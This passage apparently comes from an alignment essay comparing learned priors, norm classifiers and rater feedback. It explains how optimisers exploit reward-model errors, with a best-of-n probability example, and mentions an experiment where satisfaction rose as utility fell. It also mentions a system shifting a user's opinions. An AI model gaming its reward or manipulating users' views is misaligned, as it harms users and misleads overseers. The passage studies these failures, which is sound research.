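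These results suggest that priors are not the only way to get good behaviour in new settings. Norm classifiers and rewards inferred by IRL have themselves had mixed results in unfamiliar settings. Among priors, the case for pretraining is strongest, because human writing covers far more situations than any set of demonstrations or ratings. But a pretrained model may correctly predict that people would disapprove of an act in an unfamiliar situation and still do it.

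#### Strong optimisation

Any learned reward contains mistakes, and an optimiser tends to find the ones that pay. Suppose a reward model scores 99 replies in 100 correctly but gives the remaining one, which is harmful, a higher score than any good reply. A system that writes one reply will be harmful 1 per cent of the time. If it writes n replies and submits the one with the highest score, the chance of harm is

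1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 per cent for n = 10 and 63 per cent for n = 100. The calculation is the same whether the reward model learned from thumbs, comic strips, expert records or a declaration of human rights.

In the shopping experiment, the reward was learned from immediate ratings, and satisfaction kept rising as utility fell. None of the experiments on norm classifiers or inferred moral values optimised its reward as hard in an open setting such as conversation, so the classifiers and values may appear stable only because they have not been tested under that much optimisation. The norm against breaking vases held despite a hostile judge in the experiment by Peschl and colleagues, but a stronger optimiser would exploit any errors in such norms more thoroughly.

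Hindsight removes one exploitable error, the rater's inflated expectations, without adding an ethical prior. The separate reward model that Malomgré and Simoens propose might help in another way, since experts could search it for errors before an agent exploited them. But the separation also has a drawback, because a fixed reward model will keep rewarding a new trick until an expert finds it, whereas raters judging a system's latest outputs may notice the trick and mark it down.

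#### The passage of time

The most obvious feature of a fixed prior is that it stays the same over the years, which has both benefits and drawbacks when people's values change. Feedback changes with people's opinions, even when the system itself has changed those opinions. Bob, for example, would have rated his conversion favourably as soon as it was complete.

Malomgré and Simoens want a prior that lasts because people maintain it, with a record of every version so that an expert can find and repair any part that has gone out of date. This is more attractive than either a fixed standard or a running average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It depends on somebody noticing what needs repair, though, and nobody can learn from the prior alone that people have begun to use a system in a way its designers never considered. OpenAI learned from watching how people used ChatGPT that they had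 started to ask it for deeply personal advice. The company wrote after the GPT-4o episode that it had not seen this as much even a year earlier.
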